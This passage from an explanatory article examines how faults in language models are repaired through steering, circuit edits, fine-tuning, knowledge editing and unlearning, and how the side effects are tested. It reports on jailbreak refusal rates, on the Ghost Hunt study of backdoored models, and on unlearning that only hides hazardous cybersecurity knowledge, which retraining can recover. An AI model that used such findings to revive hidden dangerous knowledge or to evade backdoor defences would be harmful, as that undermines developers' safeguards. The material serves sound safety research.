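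The settings $\rho$ and $\beta$ control the edit's overall size and how many components it affects. With $\rho = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.75$, the threshold is 0.3. A component with a similarity of 0.2 stays as it is, one with 0.35 gets a strength of $\lambda = 0.5$, and one with −0.5 gets −2. Each edit is a rank-one change, like ROME's, and requires no training. It amplifies what the component already writes along the vector, or weakens it if $\lambda$ is negative.

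On Llama 2 7B, this raised the refusal rate for harmful requests disguised by jailbreak attacks from 49.9% to 88.2%. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts that merely look dangerous from 60.1% to 66.4%. Ordinary steering, at a strength that gave a similar rate on those harmless prompts (65.8%), stopped only 60.5% of the attacks. But the intervention also lowered average accuracy on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions, from 35.5% to 28.0% in the 7B model and from 51.8% to 35.7% in the 70B version.

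The similarity score measures what a component writes but doesn't test whether the behaviour depends on it, so it is weaker evidence of a cause than a tested circuit. The results for refusal also differ from those of Sun and colleagues, who found that edits to a few attention heads produced most of the effect and that editing only MLP neurons was much less effective. C-ΔΘ changes only MLP weights and still produces strong refusals. The models differ, but the most likely explanation is again that a behaviour can be changed in several places.

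### Ordinary training as the baseline

All of these methods have to compete with training the model in the usual way. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, made an early comparison, trying to stop GPT-2 small from writing toxic text. They learned a mask over the 11,611 connections between its components and ended up cutting just 12. They also fine-tuned the whole model to make toxic text improbable while keeping ordinary text probable. Toxicity runs from 0 to 1, and a lower loss is better:

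| Model | Toxicity after the worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text that follows toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated the toxicity and did no harm on ordinary text, but the fine-tuned model did badly on ordinary text that followed something toxic. Cutting the circuit's connections hardly affected performance on such text, but it removed much less toxicity. Li and colleagues didn't try milder fine-tuning that removed only as much toxicity as the cuts did, which might have done less damage.

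Sun and colleagues also compared their edits with fine-tuning on the small set of examples they had used to build the steering vector. Full fine-tuning made the models refuse more but often harmed their other abilities, and the smallest possible version of LoRA did almost nothing. However, they trained only on examples of the desired behaviour, without the examples a developer would normally include to preserve the models' other abilities.

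### A comparison that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would repair the same fault in the same model, changing only which parameters are trained. One version would train the identified circuit, and another would train randomly chosen parameters, as many from each matrix as the circuit contains. Others would train the whole model and a properly tuned LoRA. Every version would use the same repair examples, the same examples of behaviour to preserve, and several random seeds.

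The researchers would then adjust the strength of each version until all of them corrected the fault equally often on new prompts, and compare the damage elsewhere. They would also reword the prompts and try to bring the fault back with a little retraining, because Guo and colleagues found the largest differences in those tests. Their study of facts comes closest to this design, and its results favour choosing parameters by mechanism. For faults of behaviour, the nearest equivalent is the test of C-ΔΘ with the lowest-ranked parts, which had mixed results.

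If changing the circuit's parameters worked better than changing the same number of random ones, finding the circuit would be worth the effort. If the two worked equally well and both beat full fine-tuning, the benefit would come from changing fewer parameters, and developers could skip the search. If well-designed ordinary training matched them all, the repair wouldn't require a circuit, though a circuit would still help to explain a fault, or to expose one that isn't apparent from the data, as in SHIFT.

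## Can an edit be kept free of side effects?

Across 20 separate repairs with RESCUE, the models kept an average of 99.4% of their performance on eight other tests. That is encouraging, but an edit can go wrong without lowering such scores. It may change one fact in the model but not the facts that depend on it. The old behaviour may return when a user rewords the question or a developer trains the model further. And an edit that does no visible harm alone may contribute to a collapse after hundreds of edits.

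### Damage to other behaviour

Some damage is likely because models reuse their parts. A rank-one edit changes the output for every input whose key overlaps with the edited key. Li and Subramani found that performance on a task fell about as much when they disabled another task's attention heads and MLP blocks as when they disabled its own. Shone and Dunlap describe a single "John" neuron that contributes to two unrelated facts.

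*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports experiments that steered one behaviour at a time in three models and measured the effects on other behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a statistically significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. In Gemma 3 4B, steering the model's initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent changed 9.

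Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007, whereas the median significant effect was more than 0.2. So the side effects came from the particular directions and not from disturbing the model in general. Some of these effects may be harmless or welcome, since the count includes any significant change.

Removing a fact can also leave an error in its place. Shone and Dunlap suppressed the neurons that helped Llama 3.1 8B recall that García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. According to 新智元, the model then named Borges, another famous Latin American writer, rather than admitting ignorance or giving no answer.

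### What stronger steering costs

A simple model shows why turning up the strength eventually stops being worthwhile. Suppose the steering vector adds $s$ to the log-odds of the wanted word for each unit of strength $\alpha$, and the log-odds without steering are $b$. The word's probability is then:

$$p(\alpha) = \sigma(b + s\alpha)$$

With $b = -3$ and $s = 1$ (invented numbers), the results are:

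| Strength | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wanted word | 5% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 99% |

Going from 2 to 4 gains 46 percentage points, and going from 6 to 8 gains only 4. Yet both steps push the activations equally far from their normal values. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports this pattern for steering against toxicity and towards fear and sadness. The effect levelled off as strength increased, while the text became much more repetitive and its perplexity rose sharply. (Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model.)

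Steering can make a model's replies much less coherent and relevant than asking for the behaviour in the prompt does. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompting, and 44.0 for relevance to the topic, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of prompt. Steering matched or beat prompting at producing personality traits and misaligned behaviour, but it was much worse at imitating public figures, which takes specific knowledge.

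*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on two models. Any activation-steering method that produced more of the target behaviour than prompting also caused more side effects overall. Steering is still useful because an operator can turn it up to get a stronger effect.

Other results are more favourable. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes steering a model towards seven types of question. For five of them, steering made the questions match the target type better, and the writing stayed fluent except at large strengths. So there is often a usable middle range of strengths, but *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that people currently find it by trial and error.

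Steering activations more selectively also helps. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares three methods on Qwen3.6-27B. As strength increased, uniform steering moved the activations further from normal and made the text less coherent. With the two more selective methods, the shift stayed about the same size.

### When broken text passes for a correction

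A test that measures only how often a fault occurs will count gibberish as a success. In an invented example, a model gives harmful replies to 80 of 100 harmful requests and refuses the other 20. After strong steering, it gives 5 harmful replies, 25 refusals and 70 unreadable replies. The rate of harmful replies has fallen from 80% to 5%, but the model refuses only five more requests than before.

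In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues reported in *Ghost Hunt* on attempts to steer 16 models out of backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. A model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph may still score the correct option highest.

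An investigator should therefore have the replies graded as correct, faulty or broken, and report all three rates. Garg and colleagues used four further checks when testing TRACE:

- how repetitive the text was
- how much the probability of the replies had changed
- what share of the tokens the method had edited
- how often it spoiled replies that had been safe to begin with

### Facts that should change together

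Changing one fact usually means that others should change too, and researchers call these consequences ripple effects. In an example from *ChainEdit* (2025), an editor changes the name of Alice's father to Carol. The model still says that Alice's mother is Rose, although Carol's spouse is Mary. Changing the mother to Mary assumes that a child's parents are married to each other, which isn't always true. Someone has to decide which consequences an edit should have before anyone can test for them.

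RippleEdits is a benchmark for this. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains several of its tests using an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. *SUIT* (2025), which introduces an editing method of that name, reports scores after 100 single edits about well-known subjects:

| Question after the edit | What should happen | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the new sibling's sibling? | Changes to Prince | 21.0% | 25.7% | 18.8% |
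| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Changes | 48.2% | 49.7% | 25.6% |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Changes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Who is the sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson? | Changes | 100% | 100% | 13.1% |
| Who is Prince's mother? | Stays the same | 59.7% | 50.0% | 22.0% |

AlphaEdit and SUIT passed every test that used another name for the subject, but failed every test that referred to the subject indirectly. These methods attach the new answer to a key computed from the subject's name, which may explain the failures. The question about Paisley Park Records never mentions Prince, and the model may identify the label's founder only after the edited layers. But the three identical scores of zero could also come from a problem with that part of the test.

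MEMIT's 13.1% suggests that many of its edits failed, so its other scores are of little use for judging ripple effects. The two better methods' results in the last row are more worrying, because that row covers facts that a single edit should have left unchanged.

*PropMEND* (2025) warns that a model can answer some RippleEdits questions by copying from the edited fact. For example, the right answer to the question about Prince Rogers Nelson is the name the editor inserted. The question about the sibling's profession is a better test of whether the model can use the new fact.

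### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Some developers try to make models forget dangerous knowledge, a process researchers call unlearning. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which a model could appear to have forgotten something on standard tests, but different questions showed that the information was recoverable.

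Shone and Dunlap looked inside the models for the cause of this gap. Their November 2026 case study examines models trained with various methods to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of these methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

新智元 reports the results of a test on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. When the 23 models had to choose A, B, C or D, some scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Fourteen of the models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

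By comparing neurons before and after unlearning, Shone and Dunlap found two main ways in which the knowledge was hidden:

- **A switch.** Text about cybersecurity sets off activity that disrupts the rest of the model's computation, much as a trigger sets off a backdoor. The models that looked most successful on the standard test worked this way.
- **A block near the output.** The right answer seems to form partway through the layers, and later layers then suppress it. Some neurons that were already active on every kind of text had become many times more active.

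The comparison suggested these mechanisms, and interventions supported them. Restoring a few dozen neurons brought back some answers. Restoring so few could hardly have supplied the missing facts, so the facts must still have been in the weights.

Recognising a correct answer is easier than carrying out a task, so some of the 14 models may not have been able to readily use the knowledge they had kept. The knowledge may also still be present in the other nine but better hidden. Hiding it has some value when a company controls access to the model, but offers much less protection when anyone can download the weights and change them.

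Later training can also bring hidden knowledge back. 新智元 describes a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten, then tested them on other facts that nobody could infer from the first group. Accuracy recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning, so most of the tested facts had presumably survived.

Knowledge that has both harmful and legitimate uses may be impossible to remove completely without damaging a model's general knowledge, if the two are closely connected. Anthropic raises this problem in its account of GRAM, an experimental method for controlling access to such knowledge.

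### How edits add up

Repeated edits can destroy a model's general abilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in 20 rounds of 100. In the first rounds, the edits worked and the model kept its general language abilities. Edit success and general abilities both declined rapidly after round 10 and had almost disappeared by round 20.

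To explain this, the researchers split each MLP weight matrix into simple parts by singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part takes the input's component along one direction, $v_i$, multiplies it by a strength, $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along another direction, $u_i$. Much of the model's ability depends on a few strong parts. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the strongest parts, which made up 5% of the total strength, the model retained about 62.6% of its original performance.

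Randomly changing the input directions of the strong parts sharply reduced performance, while changes of the same size to the weakest parts made little difference. Over the 20 rounds of edits, the strongest directions gradually rotated almost 90 degrees from where they had started.

The timing is not a perfect match. One measure of how far the strong parts had drifted changed sharply only after about round 15, when performance had already been falling for several rounds. Better evidence comes from REVIVE, the researchers' method for protecting these parts. It writes each proposed edit as a grid of coefficients $\alpha_{ij}$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the amount that the edit sends from input direction $v_j$ to output direction $u_i$. It then sets to zero every coefficient that involves one of the $k$ strongest directions. For $k = 1$ and a small invented edit:

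$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0.3 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

With this protection, MEMIT's edits to Llama 3 still had a success rate of 83.45% on a question-answering benchmark after 10,000 edits, whereas they failed much sooner without it.

Studies differ greatly on how many edits a model can take before its general abilities collapse. *ManiEdit* (2026) tested edits that inserted free-form text into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Two methods, AnyEdit and RECT, reduced accuracy on three language tasks to nearly zero within 100 edits, and a third, MOSE, did so by 500. But *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), which introduced MOSE, reports that the method preserved the general abilities of Llama 3 8B over 500 edits to single facts. The models and kinds of edit differ, and each paper favours its own method, so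 an independent comparison would be more convincing.

One task in the ManiEdit test is to say whether a text is positive or negative. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score near zero suggests the model has stopped giving usable answers. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) describes this failure in a test of medical edits, where Llama models edited with MEMIT scored zero on general knowledge and school mathematics because they produced nonsense such as random punctuation. AlphaEdit preserved most abilities after 100 edits.

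A model's design can make edits easier to contain. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes only selected entries in a memory indexed by short sequences of words. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks, although its score for recognising paraphrases fell more than the others. This method requires a model built with such a memory.

### A sound test of an edit

A sound test therefore has to cover more than the prompt that exposed the fault. The hardest part is choosing the close neighbours. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives a useful example, in which an editor changes the US president from Biden to Trump. The first lady should change as well, but the country's capital, currency, language and continent should not. The table applies the same idea to Anthropic's fault with Russian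 replies:

| Part of the test | New president | Replies in Russian |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | "Who leads the US government?" | Other English messages from people in distress |
| Neighbours that should change | The first lady | Unwanted replies in Spanish or Arabic, if they have the same cause |
| Neighbours that should not change | Capital, currency, language, continent | Replies to Russian messages, translations into Russian |
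| Broad abilities | Written answers in several subjects | The same |
| Long conversations | The president's name after many turns | The reply language after many turns |
| Later training | All of the above after further training | The same |

Long conversations need a separate test because the effect of steering can accumulate over the tokens of a reply, and an instruction can lose its effect as the context grows. The retraining test should include ordinary training on unrelated data and training on data close to the original fault.

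The investigator should run the original and edited models on the same questions. Suppose the original answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the edited model answers 680. If each model had answered a separate set of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.1 percentage points, so a 2-point fall could easily be chance. But suppose both answered the same set, and 30 answers changed from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. If the edit had no real effect, we'd expect the 40 changes to split about evenly, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$. The difference of 20 is more than three times that, which is strong evidence of damage.

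Testing many neighbours risks false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, 60 tests will produce about three even if the edit changed nothing. The investigator should repeat any test that shows damage, using new prompts.

### What zero failures can prove

Suppose the repaired model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1 - p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which the probability falls to 5%:

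$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

A rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require about 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure in the original 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

The tests also have to be independent. Suppose an investigator samples 100 replies to each of 30 prompts. If the fault depends almost entirely on the prompt, this is closer to 30 tests than to 3,000, and the upper bound is about 9.5%.

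Even a large independent sample supports conclusions only about inputs like those in the sample. If the tests contain only short English messages, the bound doesn't apply to long conversations or to messages in Spanish. It also doesn't cover deliberate attempts to find a prompt that brings the fault back. Some faults are also too rare for such a sample to catch. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts found four serious incidents, or about one in 120 million, so a random sample of 3,000 would almost certainly have contained none.

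### What a formal guarantee would need

A formal guarantee would replace sampling with a proof covering every input in a defined set. The proof would first need a precise statement of what must not happen. A program can check fairly well whether a reply is in English, but nobody has an exact mathematical definition of harmful advice.

The proof would also have to cover an enormous number of inputs: with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Since no computer can try them all, verification software calculates the range of values that each layer could produce. These ranges tend to become too wide. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $x - x$ is always 0, but software that treats the two terms separately gives a range from −1 to 1. Over dozens of layers, such errors can grow until the calculated range allows almost any output.

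A proof that an edit has no side effects would apply only to the exact weights and arithmetic it assumed, so a later edit or a change of number format could invalidate it. If the model uses tools, the proof would also need assumptions about what those tools can return.

Narrower guarantees are more practical. AlphaEdit's projection would guarantee that one matrix's outputs stay unchanged for every protected key if it didn't have to treat weak directions as empty. Conditional steering offers a stronger guarantee because it leaves the model unchanged whenever its detector doesn't fire. The rate of side effects on ordinary prompts therefore can't exceed the rate at which the detector fires on them. An operator can measure that firing rate on millions of prompts without having anyone grade the replies. If the detector didn't fire on any of 3 million independent, ordinary prompts, the 95% upper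 confidence bound on the rate of side effects for similar prompts would be about one in a million. But a detector that never fires would also pass this test, so the operator also has to check that the edit corrects the fault.
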